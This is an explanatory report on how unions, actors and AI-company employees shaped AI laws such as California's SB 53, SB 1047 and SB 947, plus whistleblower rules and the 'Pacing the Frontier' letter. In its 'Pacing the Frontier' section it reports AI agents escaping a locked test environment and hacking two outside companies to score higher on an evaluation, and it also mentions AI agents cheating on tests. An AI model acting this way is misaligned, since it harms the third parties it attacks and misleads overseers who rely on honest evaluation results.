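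The best-documented reason is general distrust of technology companies. In its principles, the AFL-CIO complained that elected officials were trusting AI developers to act responsibly "when we know they are failing to protect people from harm". Safety organisations make a similar argument against voluntary commitments, and people can accept it without any view on whether chatbots will help terrorists. It also fits unions' experience that employers' promises mean more once they are in an enforceable contract. But distrust would explain support for almost any bill the industry disliked, and it did not stop the unions from backing a bill that Anthropic had endorsed.

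SB 53 also offered labour a few modest direct benefits. It reserved for unions three of the 14 seats on the consortium that would design CalCompute, the public computing cluster. The consortium also had to recommend how the project could give priority to existing public-sector workers, which could matter to SEIU because it represents many of them. The bill's whistleblower clause was a labour right too, though it covered a small number of well-paid employees.

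Distrust and the ease of registering a position probably explain most of the support. The number of unions behind each bill is consistent with this. Nineteen union bodies, including those of nurses, teachers, machinists, firefighters and film crews, signed the letter for SB 7, the workplace bill, while three registered for SB 53. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the state federation says it represents 1,300 unions, so its support counts for more than one name. But the individual unions that acted separately mostly did so for SB 7.

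### How California limited firing by software

Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat from Stockton, wrote SB 7, which he called the No Robo Bosses Act. It would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire a worker. If an employer relied mainly on software for such a decision, a person would have had to check it against other evidence, such as personnel files or the worker's output. Employers would also have had to give 30 days' notice before using these systems for employment decisions, and workers could have requested a year of the data behind those decisions, according to Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*.

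The unions and their allies made their case to Newsom in a letter of 3 October 2025, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, published as *SB 7 (McNerney)* (2025). They described Amazon Flex drivers who reported losing their work because of traffic jams or locked apartment buildings, and nurses whom gig-work apps had removed for missing shifts when they were ill or their cars had broken down. They also cited a survey in which 60 per cent of managers said they used generative AI for decisions about raises, promotions and dismissals, and 20 per cent let software make final decisions without human input. They didn't identify the survey, so readers could not judge its sample or methods. The examples of drivers and nurses were more persuasive because they showed problems that a human reviewer could have caught.

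A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce, which included retailers and grocers, opposed SB 7. It objected particularly to treating independent contractors as employees, which it said would raise their cost to small businesses. The bill passed the Assembly by 45 votes to 17 and the Senate by 28 to 9. It met more resistance than SB 53, which drew seven votes against in the Assembly and had passed the Senate unanimously in May. This was to be expected because SB 7 affected any employer using such software, while SB 53 affected a handful of AI companies.

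Newsom vetoed SB 7 on 13 October, two weeks after signing SB 53, the bill on catastrophic risk. Labour had backed both bills, but more unions had asked for SB 7. Newsom agreed that unregulated software could harm workers but called the bill "overly broad" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). He objected to requiring notices for "even the most innocuous tools" and to limiting the use of customer ratings, which he thought could stop companies from rewarding their best workers. He also wanted to see how forthcoming state privacy regulations worked before adding a law.

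McNerney returned in 2026 with SB 947. The state labour federation sponsored the bill, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 947* (2026), just as the safety organisations had sponsored SB 53. An early version would have allowed workers or their representatives to sue, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) reports that the final law leaves enforcement to the state labour commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors. The Assembly passed the bill by 53 votes to 14 and the Senate by 28 to 10, according to the California State Senate, and Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026.

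Under the law, an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies on it "primarily", a human must corroborate the result with the underlying data or other evidence, and the employer must drop the result if it turns out to be inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. Suppose a warehouse system flags a worker as unproductive and recommends dismissal. Before approving the dismissal, a supervisor would have to look at the worker's output or speak to colleagues, and might find that a broken scanner had caused the low score. The worker would get a written notice only if the employer went ahead.

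The law does not define "primarily", as the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out. An employer might therefore argue that a score was only one factor among several and did not need corroboration. The law does not take effect until July 2027, so nobody yet knows how courts will treat that argument.

McNerney's second bill, SB 947, gave Newsom most of what he had asked for. SB 7 would have covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion, whereas SB 947 covers only discipline and dismissal. It requires employers to tell workers after using the software rather than before, and it lets customer reviews count as corroborating evidence. It leaves out independent contractors, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). That exclusion was a serious concession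 for the unions, because the delivery drivers and app-based nurses in their 2025 letter were gig workers. These changes explain the governor's signature better than any help from AI safety organisations does, though growing public anxiety about AI may also have mattered.

Newsom signed other workplace bills at the same time. AB 1883 bars employers from using AI surveillance to infer workers' emotions or collect data about their nervous systems. SB 951 requires employers that automate jobs to identify which jobs and functions the technology is replacing, in the layoff notices that state law already requires. The state federation had sponsored a more ambitious proposal for 60 days' notice of technological displacement, according to Capitol Weekly's *Shaping AI’s effect on employment in California*. Gonzalez praised "four first-in-the-nation bills" in TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom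 signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026). The three bills described here regulate how employers may watch and dismiss workers and what they must disclose when they automate jobs, but none prevents employers from replacing workers with AI.

### Data centres divide the unions

Bloomberg Law's *AI Schism Grips Washington as Tech, Labor Vie for Upper Hand* (2026) reported that the AFL-CIO sponsored a meeting in Washington in March 2026 on how to respond to AI's threat to workers, two days after an event celebrating AI that technology companies had funded. Labour and the industry did differ, but the contrast hid a disagreement among unions about whether they wanted the AI boom to slow down.

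Construction unions see data centres as a source of well-paid work and believe a moratorium on building them would hurt their members, although Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, both usually close to labour, have supported one. Chrissy Lynch, who leads the AFL-CIO in Massachusetts, also rejected a moratorium at the federation's convention in June 2026. She argued that unions could help build data centres responsibly and that hospitals and universities needed them, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*.

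Jamie Brown, president of National Nurses United, was much more pessimistic at the same convention. She said that billionaires had promised easier work while having "every interest in de-skilling and replacing us". Electricians can earn wages building a new data centre, and some will stay on to maintain it, but for Brown's members the same centre may run software that employers use to cut nursing jobs.

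The convention kept both sides together by passing a resolution calling on politicians to choose between Big Tech's pursuit of profit and working people. It supported "responsible and careful technological change", wording that both builders and nurses could accept. In effect, the federation supports building the infrastructure while restricting what employers do with it. If those restrictions reduced demand for data centres, the delegates who voted for the resolution could divide.

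Rules on AI developers avoid most of this conflict, because a published safety plan neither stops construction nor protects a nurse from being replaced. This may be why a construction union supported SB 53, while none signed the 2025 letter for SB 7 or, in its own name, the 2026 letter to Congress. This is a guess, since only one construction union is on SB 53's list of supporters and there is no statement of its reasons.

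Some unions also cooperate with AI companies. In December 2023 the AFL-CIO and Microsoft announced a partnership to share information about AI with union leaders and include workers' views in its development. The partnership included a framework for Microsoft to remain neutral when workers tried to organise. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers announced a training academy for teachers with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Such agreements give unions some influence but could also make them reluctant to criticise their partners. The teachers' union still signed the April 2026 letter, which accused the Trump administration of serving "tech oligarchs". But that letter focused on employers, so it is weak evidence that the union would oppose its funders over rules for developers.

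Rob Atkinson, who then led the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank close to the technology industry, thinks the unions' approach is mistaken. He told reporters in 2025 that "worker-replacing technologies" had often made society richer, even as jobs such as lift operator declined, and that limits on AI would slow wage growth. He wanted unions to press Congress for better help for displaced workers. The AFL-CIO wants that help too, but Atkinson's argument leaves open who bears the losses in the meantime. A nurse who loses a job at 55 may not benefit from higher average wages ten years later. Seth Harris, a labour adviser to President Biden, replied that it was reasonable to limit the risks to workers while AI's effects on employment were still uncertain.

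### Should AI safety start with work?

Some researchers think labour's concerns belong on the AI safety agenda. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) argue in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* that safety research focuses too heavily on harmful content, manipulation and existential risks. In their view, the greatest immediate risk may be the loss of human agency and economic dignity at work.

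They cite research on online labour markets, which found that postings for writing and coding work fell by 21 per cent after ChatGPT appeared, and those for image-making by 17 per cent after image generators arrived. They connect this with a standard economic account in which workers save during their earning years and spend in retirement, which is possible only if they can roughly predict their income. If AI makes careers unstable, people have to save more against sudden losses, and those with little to save suffer most. The gains go largely to the owners of AI companies, whose wealth does not depend on wages.

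In their most interesting argument, which draws on work by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, they suggest that people influence society partly because institutions need their labour. A government or company that needs few workers has less reason to listen to them, and strikes lose their force. Humans could lose control gradually, without any model escaping from its developer or killing anyone. This would not qualify as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because no single incident would cause the harm.

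The evidence for the wider claim is weaker than the reasoning behind it. A fall in freelance postings shows that AI can replace some tasks, but it is weak evidence about total employment, and Hazra and colleagues themselves cite economists who found that automation generally creates new tasks too. The paper's proposed remedies include support for displaced workers, royalties for people whose work trains AI models, and a broader range of voices in policymaking. Unions have experience with all of these, while specialists in biological weapons or model deception have no obvious advantage. The case for governments to address AI's effects on work is therefore stronger than the case for safety researchers to switch to studying them. California's legislature advanced bills on both safety and work on 12 September 2025, when the Assembly passed SB 53 and the Senate gave final approval to SB 7.

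## Why did actors and other entertainers join?

The actors' union SAG-AFTRA belongs to the AFL-CIO and represents about 160,000 performers and broadcasters. It won contract terms on AI in 2023, before most other unions had asked for any. Its demands concern who may copy a performer's face or voice, which SB 1047 did not address.

### What the 2023 strikes won

Hollywood's writers went on strike on 2 May 2023 and reached a tentative deal with the studios on 24 September, according to Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*. Under their contract, AI-generated text does not count as literary material, so a studio cannot hand a writer an AI-generated screenplay and pay only for a rewrite. Studios cannot require writers to use AI and must tell writers if any material given to them is AI-generated, as the Writers Guild of America West's *Know Your Rights* (2026) explains.

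AI was perhaps the biggest obstacle to ending the actors' 118-day strike, according to The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill*. The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, says the studios had wanted to scan background actors, pay them for half a day and use the scans for any purpose, including training AI. The contract that ended the strike requires producers to give an actor a reasonably specific description of how they will use a digital replica, and to get the actor's consent to that use.

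If a studio scans an actor for a supporting role and uses the replica in scenes that would have taken her three days to shoot, it generally owes her three days' pay plus residuals, the payments performers receive when a film is shown again. To use the replica in a different film, the studio usually has to get her consent again and negotiate another fee, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101*.

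The contract had gaps. The union told its members in *A.I. Consent* (2024) that a producer can refuse to hire an actor who won't be scanned. Studios may also create "synthetic performers", which resemble no recognisable actor, if they notify the union and bargain over payment. Justine Bateman, an actor and filmmaker who had advised the union on AI, attacked the union for accepting synthetic performers, according to Axios' *Actors get AI compensation in historic contract* (2023). The union's leaders replied in the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections* (2023) that they needed some language in the contract before they could improve it. The contract passed with 78 per cent approval.

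A union contract binds only the producers who sign it, so harder bargaining could not have protected performers from strangers who make pornographic deepfakes or AI companies that train models on films. This was the largest gap in their protection, and they needed legislation to close it. The Verge reported that in 2024 SAG-AFTRA was tracking 18 state and federal AI bills besides SB 1047, mostly on replicas, deepfakes and copyright.

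### Why the union wrote in support of SB 1047

The union's priorities in California that year were two bills on digital replicas. AB 2602 prohibits contract clauses that let a digital replica replace a performer's work, unless the clause describes the intended uses and a lawyer or union represented the performer. AB 1836 requires the estate's consent before anyone uses a digital replica of a dead performer.

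SAG-AFTRA stayed out of the debate on SB 1047 until the bill had passed the legislature, according to Variety. It then wrote to Governor Newsom on 9 September 2024, the first time it had backed an AI bill that was not directly about its industry. The union's Sacramento lobbyist, Shane Gusman, wrote that people had made deepfake pornography of members, and called the bill "a measured first step". His argument fits the bill poorly, because SB 1047 dealt with disasters and would not have helped an actress in a fake video. But the union knew what the bill covered, because its letter also described the safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024).

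Jeffrey Bennett, the union's general counsel, gave a better reason. He told Variety that members had experienced one danger of AI firsthand, and that the bill covered only expensive systems capable of mass harm. He saw no reason not to require basic precautions for such systems.

Performers also have a more direct quarrel with AI developers than most workers do. A nurse's complaint is usually about her hospital, but an actor may believe an AI company has taken her work or her voice. Scarlett Johansson said that OpenAI had released a chatbot voice "eerily similar" to hers after she declined to take part. OpenAI denied copying her and paused the voice, according to Music Times' *U.S. Revives 'No Fakes Act' as AI Voice and Face Cloning Expands* (2026). Distrust of the companies could also lead people who doubted the catastrophe argument to support regulation. The comedian Adam Conover dismissed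 much of the talk about a robot uprising as marketing, but he supported SB 1047 because he thought the industry's billionaires were causing real risks and doing too little about them.

On 24 September more than 125 entertainers and executives, including Jane Fonda, Pedro Pascal and Shonda Rhimes, published an open letter asking Newsom to sign SB 1047. They thanked him for signing the replica bills the week before but argued that this bill was "about protecting everyone", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom* (2024). The union's president, Fran Drescher, its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, and 12 members of its national board also signed the letter.

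The bill's sponsors helped to organise this kind of support. A campaign page, *Help spread the word!*, asked influencers to post short videos and offered them talking points and draft scripts from the sponsors. The support may still have been sincere. An anonymous and evidently sympathetic source in touch with the celebrities told The Verge that one of the signatories had written the open letter and that many had read the whole bill. Sean Astin, a *Lord of the Rings* actor on the union's board, also published his own detailed letter, in which he argued that no other bill tried to regulate the largest language models.

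Variety reported that other Hollywood unions and companies did not get involved. The National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA, 2024) was a small exception. It wrote to Newsom with a fellow of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asking him to sign SB 1047 and AB 2013, a bill on training data that mattered more directly to voice actors.

### Did the replica laws divide the coalition?

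Newsom signed the two replica bills at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters on 17 September and vetoed SB 1047 twelve days later. Before the veto, The Verge's anonymous source said some celebrities felt Newsom had "played them". They suspected him of celebrating the replica bills to make people think he had signed all the AI bills actors cared about.

A governor can weaken a coalition by giving one member what it wants most, because that member then has less reason to keep fighting, even if it never changes sides. However, the union's leaders signed the artists' letter a week after Newsom had signed their bills, which is evidence against the simplest version of this theory. The replica laws were also probably not a concession to soften the veto, since Newsom had good reasons to sign them whatever he planned to do about SB 1047. The Senate had passed AB 2602 by 37 votes to 1, according to the Los Angeles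 Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* (2024). The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, had dropped its opposition after amendments protected free speech and standard post-production techniques, according to Variety.

The union's conduct in the following year is better evidence. SAG-AFTRA was not one of the three labour organisations that registered support for SB 53 in September 2025. It sponsored its own copyright bill, AB 412, during that session. In October it thanked Newsom for signing another likeness law, SB 683, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action ‘Against AI Abuse’*. The union may have been content to leave SB 53 to the state labour federation. Still, it seems to have been willing to lend its name and its famous members to a safety bill in the final weeks, while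 putting most of its lobbying into its own bills.

Newsom therefore had little need to make a separate deal with the actors. Their demands were also easier to meet than the safety groups' were. The replica laws mainly burdened film producers, whose trade association had stopped objecting, while SB 1047 would have burdened AI companies that were still fighting it. A separate deal is most tempting when the main opponent of one partner's demands has already stopped objecting, as was the case for the actors in 2024.

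### Performers, studios and record labels

Entertainers have demands of AI developers too, mostly about training data. In September 2024, Newsom also signed AB 2013, which SAG-AFTRA, the Authors Guild, a music publishers' association and the Transparency Coalition had jointly urged him to sign. Since January 2026, the law has required developers to provide summaries of their training data. These must cover the sources or owners of the datasets and whether the developer bought or licensed them, according to the Transparency Coalition (2024). The law does not require developers to list every work or pay for any. Deana Igelsrud of the Concept Art Association, which represents artists who design the look of films and games, told Variety, "It's very general, but it's a start."

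AB 412 would go further by requiring developers to tell copyright owners how they used the owners' material in training. SAG-AFTRA sponsored the bill with NAVA and the talent agency Creative Artists Agency, according to KQED's *Hollywood Actors Take the Fight Against AI to Sacramento*. In October 2026, the unions for actors, writers, directors and musicians also filed a joint brief supporting the *New York Times* in its copyright case against Microsoft and OpenAI.

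Studios' interests are more mixed. They could sue a company that trains on their films, but they could also sell it a licence and keep the money. In December 2024 the Writers Guild wrote to the heads of seven companies, including Disney and Netflix, asking them to stop the "theft" of writers' work. Its magazine, Written By, described this as urging studios to "come off the sidelines". The writers' 2026 contract requires companies to notify the guild in writing if they license scripts, or productions based on them, for training commercial AI, and to mention any payment to writers in the notice. According to the guild's summary, the clause does not require consent.

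Actors and studios disagree most about synthetic performers. Before the 2026 contract talks, SAG-AFTRA was expected to propose a "Tilly Tax", named after the AI-generated "actress" Tilly Norwood. Producers who used a synthetic performer would pay the equivalent of a human actor's wages into a compensation fund. The studios rejected the idea, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*. Under the tentative agreement, producers may not give a synthetic performer a role that a union member could play unless the synthetic performer adds "significant additional value", and they must bargain with the union first. If that bargaining fails, the union can seek damages from an arbitrator. The agreement does not define "significant additional value". Crabtree-Ireland thinks the uncertainty will itself deter studios, which may be true until an arbitrator rules in a studio's favour.

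Performers, studios and labels agree much more about strangers who copy a voice. The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill reintroduced in May 2026, would give everyone a property right in their own voice and likeness. Anybody who found an unauthorised replica online could demand its removal, and a platform that knowingly hosted it could be liable. The bill makes exceptions for news, parody and criticism. According to Mondaq's *Trademark Law Alert*, people could license the right during their lifetime but not transfer it, so a label could not buy a living singer's voice outright.

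Universal Music, Sony Music, Warner Music, Disney, SAG-AFTRA and YouTube all support the bill. Labels and studios make money by licensing famous voices and faces, and unauthorised copies make those less valuable. Performers also want control over what their replicas say and do. The bill limits the liability of platforms that remove replicas quickly, which helps explain YouTube's support. None of these reasons implies support for safety plans or audits.

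The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026. But three Republican senators raised free-speech concerns and a Democrat, Alex Padilla, pointed to the burden on platforms, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*. On 21 November the head of Creative Artists Agency was still asking Congress to pass it (Galindo 2026, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*).

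NO FAKES also contains a preemption clause, according to Mondaq's *Senate Committee Advances Bill To Protect Name, Image, Likeness And Voice*. Entertainers may therefore want Congress to set a national standard on replicas while their allies defend the states' right to regulate AI. Marsha Blackburn, one of the bill's lead sponsors, is from Tennessee, whose artist-protection law figured in the 2025 Senate vote on state AI laws.

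### Publicity and votes

In December 2025 the filmmaker Daniel Kwan, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and 16 others launched the Creators Coalition on AI. More than 500 people signed up at its launch, including stars, executives and film crew, according to PetaPixel's *Creators Coalition Will Face Down the Threat From Generative AI* (2026). The group wants consent and payment for training data, protection for jobs, safeguards against deepfakes and misuse, and a central place for human creativity, but it does not oppose AI outright, according to The Decoder's *Oscar winners and Hollywood A-listers launch coalition to set AI rules*. Its list of demands does not include loss of control or biological weapons.

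Gordon-Levitt has gone further on his own. In January 2026 he testified for Utah's HB 286, which would have required AI companies to publish safety and child-protection plans. He talked about his three children and a teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, according to TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Travels to Utah to Support State’s AI Transparency Bill*. By September he was saying of AI companies that "the law should be shutting them down" (Dodds, 2026, *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Calls on Government to Shut Down and Regulate AI Companies*).

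Celebrities clearly get press attention. California's SB 1047, which set thresholds by counting computing operations, became a story about Hollywood fighting Silicon Valley, and Gordon-Levitt's trip put a Utah committee hearing in the entertainment news. There is much less evidence that they changed any votes. The actors' union and the artists wrote about SB 1047 after the legislature had passed it, so they could persuade only Newsom. He had told the Los Angeles Times that his decision on a bill like this could depend on how persuasive the last caller was. He vetoed it, although several signatories had backed him against a recall in 2021 and the director J.J. Abrams had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign.

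The Utah committee approved HB 286 unanimously after Gordon-Levitt spoke, but it might have done so without him, and the bill later died in the state senate. A letter from SAG-AFTRA members supporting NO FAKES had 16,000 signatures two days before the US Senate committee voted on the bill, according to *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures* (Fuster, 2026). By then the bill had sponsors from both parties and the support of the record labels and YouTube.

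The union itself made the most specific claim of influence. Crabtree-Ireland said that calls on the governor's office by Joely Fisher, an actress and the union's secretary-treasurer, had been "important in securing" the replica legislation's "ultimate approval". He may have overstated her influence, since he was thanking a colleague at a celebration and the bills had passed easily. Even if he was right, Fisher was speaking as a union officer about the union's own business. The artists had no comparable standing on catastrophic risk, and their letter cited a statement by more than 110 current and former employees of leading AI companies.

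## What do current and former employees of AI companies add?

The employees' statement that the artists cited in September 2024 was the second of three prominent letters from people who had worked at AI companies. Thirteen people signed the first, in June 2024, and more than a thousand signed the third, in July 2026. Unlike unions, parents and actors, employees know what happens inside the companies. Legislators may also find a warning more credible when it comes from people who build the systems. The letters relied mostly on this credibility, because the signatories could not safely reveal much of what they knew.

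### Exit agreements and the Right to Warn

OpenAI bound its employees to strict confidentiality agreements, and those who refused to sign risked losing their equity, according to Quartz. In May 2024 Vox reported that the terms for departing employees also barred them from criticising OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and dropped the threat to take back equity. He said OpenAI had never taken back equity that a former employee had earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, had refused to sign. He had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at almost all mental work.

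On 4 June Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Seven signed by name and six anonymously. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two of Google DeepMind. Five still worked at these companies, four of them anonymous signatories from OpenAI. The fifth, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, was the only current employee to sign by name.

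A group of current and former employees asked AI companies for four commitments. Companies would not use contracts or the threat of lost equity to stop people criticising them over risks. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They would let employees discuss risks openly, as long as trade secrets stay protected. They would not retaliate against anyone who goes public with confidential information after other channels have failed.

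Hilton and colleagues argued that companies know far more about their models' dangers than they have to tell governments, so employees are among the few people who can hold them accountable. Ordinary whistleblower law did not help much because it protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers involved nothing illegal. In 2024, a company that released a model without running the tests in its own safety policy might not have broken any statute, and an engineer who told a regulator might have had no protection.

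The Decoder reported that OpenAI had an anonymous integrity hotline and had recently formed a safety and security committee. Altman sat on the committee, which helps explain why the signatories wanted a way to raise concerns outside the company.

Two weeks later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its analysis of SB 1047 with three paragraphs from the letter. Committee staff argued that the bill would strengthen companies' weak obligations to share what they knew about risks, and repeated the letter's phrase about human extinction in their conclusion. They also misdated the letter and attributed it only to OpenAI employees. The Senate had already passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, so the letter was not what got it to the committee. But when trade associations were calling the bill unworkable, the letter let staff support their case by quoting people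 who had worked on the technology.

### Employees who contradicted their employers

The second letter backed a specific bill, SB 1047. On 9 September 2024, with the bill on Governor Newsom's desk, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked him to sign it, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113 names, presumably before more people signed. The signatories included Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah, the former OpenAI safety leader Jan Leike, and two people who had signed the June letter, Kokotajlo and William Saunders. The head of legal at Elon Musk's xAI also signed.

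Thirty-seven signatories worked for companies that opposed the bill, 19 of them at Google DeepMind. Their signatures are the most informative, because these employees publicly contradicted their employers while the bill was still pending. In total, more than 37 current employees signed, since some, such as Olah, worked for companies that were not opposing the bill.

The signatories gave the same warning as the bill's sponsors about biological weapons and cyberattacks. They also said it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for severe harms and adopt reasonable safeguards. Actors and parents could repeat the warning, but they could not know whether the tests were feasible. OpenAI said the bill would slow innovation, and people who had built and tested such models were well placed to judge that claim. However, many of the bill's critics objected to legal liability based on these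 tests, and a feasible test can still be a poor basis for liability. Newsom vetoed the bill 20 days later.

Neither letter revealed an unpublished test result or described a specific accident. The signatories had good reason to be careful, since disclosing such details could have broken their contracts or exposed a weakness for others to exploit. Legislators therefore learned that insiders were worried, but learned very little about what they had seen. An employee who wanted to show a regulator an unpublished test result would need legal protection.

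### Who can report a danger under SB 53?

SB 1047 would have stopped developers from silencing or punishing employees who told the attorney general that a company was breaking the law. After the veto, Newsom's expert group advised legislators to consider protecting reports about a wider range of activities, because a company could endanger the public and violate its own policies without doing anything illegal. SB 53 adopted this suggestion. *What They Are Saying*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, presented whistleblower protection as one of the bill's three main achievements.

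SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as losing control of a model in a way that injures someone. According to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the law's disclosure rules.

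Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. From 2027 the attorney general must give the legislature and governor an annual summary of the reports, with identifying details removed.

SB 53's definition of a covered employee leaves out most of a company's staff. This matters less when a developer has broken the law, because California already protects employees in general who report legal violations. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so an engineer outside the safety team who reported a breach could presumably rely on the older law. But if the company had followed every rule and she still thought a model was dangerous, she would have no violation to report, and SB 53 would not protect her because managing such risks was not her job.

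SB 53 also covered contractors until amendments dated 5 September 2025 removed them, six days before the committee's hearing, as one of several concessions to opponents. In their analysis of the bill, committee staff pointed out that it would not protect outside auditors and red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave so that the developer can fix it. Suppose a contractor and an employee on the safety team both find that a model gives expert help with a pathogen, and the developer ignores them. SB 53 would protect the employee if she went to the attorney general, but the contractor could lose her contract for doing the same. New York's legislature had passed a version of the RAISE Act that protected both, according to the staff analysis.

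SB 53 meets only some of the demands in the June 2024 letter. It creates an anonymous channel inside the company and a protected route to the attorney general, but no independent expert body. It does not protect people who go to the press or the public, even if every other channel has failed. It also does not ban agreements that stop people from criticising a company in public. The staff's summary of the definition mentions employees but not former employees, who made up eight of the letter's 13 signatories.

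The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet objected to a separate whistleblower law for one industry, even after the bill dropped contractors. They argued that existing law was enough and that "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective for research, where experts may disagree about what counts as a risk. This is a real difficulty, because two safety researchers can reach opposite conclusions from the same test result, and a company could be investigated over an honest disagreement. But the clearer rule the associations wanted, which would protect only reports of illegal acts, would leave the gap that the June 2024 signatories had complained about. SB 53 deals with the problem by setting a high threshold and covering few people.

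US Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. Like SB 53, it would protect employees who report serious dangers as well as violations of law, but it would also cover contractors.

### Pacing the Frontier

Employees' next large letter was about the speed of AI development rather than secrecy. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Altman said afterwards that the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development" while society prepared, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

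A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". On its first day, 1,134 people signed it, 867 by name and 267 anonymously, according to akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the public list. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Willison (2026) noted that the total had reached 1,324 by early August. Most signatories of the first letter had already left their companies, but this one came from current employees, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

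The signatories feared that AI systems would soon take over designing their successors, and that progress would then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. No company wanted to slow down alone, because its rivals would overtake it. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing frontier development, though they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Such tools might include ways to verify that every company was following an agreement.

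This cautious wording drew signatures from people who disagreed about a great deal. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that OpenAI's Joshua Achiam hoped the new tools would not become excessive, and that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to panic. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Their signatures show that they wanted the option of slowing down, but not that they agreed on when or how to use it.

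Encode AI, a sponsor of SB 1047 and SB 53, helped organise the statement with another non-profit, Guidelight AI Standards. The employees were therefore working with the existing coalition, though they did not necessarily share its views on particular bills.

Some legislators took up the subject quickly. *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (The Next Web) reports that Congressman Ted Lieu connected the employees' statement with a proposed "kill-switch" bill. The employees had asked the government for help because companies could not slow down alone. On 3 September five sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws turned to the companies because government was too slow, and called on them to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes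 and colleagues, 2026) refers to the need to "pace the frontier" but does not mention the employees. It cites recent reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies, so these incidents may have influenced the sponsors more than the employees' letter did.

A few employees did more than sign letters. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher on the July list, resigned in September and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested. On 5 October, company representatives and recently departed employees appeared at a New York City Council hearing on AI risk, according to KSAT. A city council has little power over frontier developers, but unlike a letter, a hearing lets council members ask witnesses what they saw.

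### How far should legislators trust these letters?

People who choose to sign a letter may hold different views from their colleagues. About 4 per cent of the workforce at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed "Pacing the Frontier" by the evening of its release, according to an estimate by Andrew Trask in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The share was 9.8 per cent at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. Trask took his staff numbers from LinkedIn, so these figures are rough. The DeepMind figure is probably too high, because some Google signatories work elsewhere in the company, such as in its cloud business.

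Some of the other 96 per cent may have agreed but not signed because they had not seen the statement or were worried about their careers. Senior researchers also seem to have signed at a much higher rate than other staff. The statement is therefore poor evidence of what the average employee thinks, but good evidence that many of the people directing the research are worried. Some signatories, including a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer, are unlikely to know more than an informed outsider about whether AI can improve itself.

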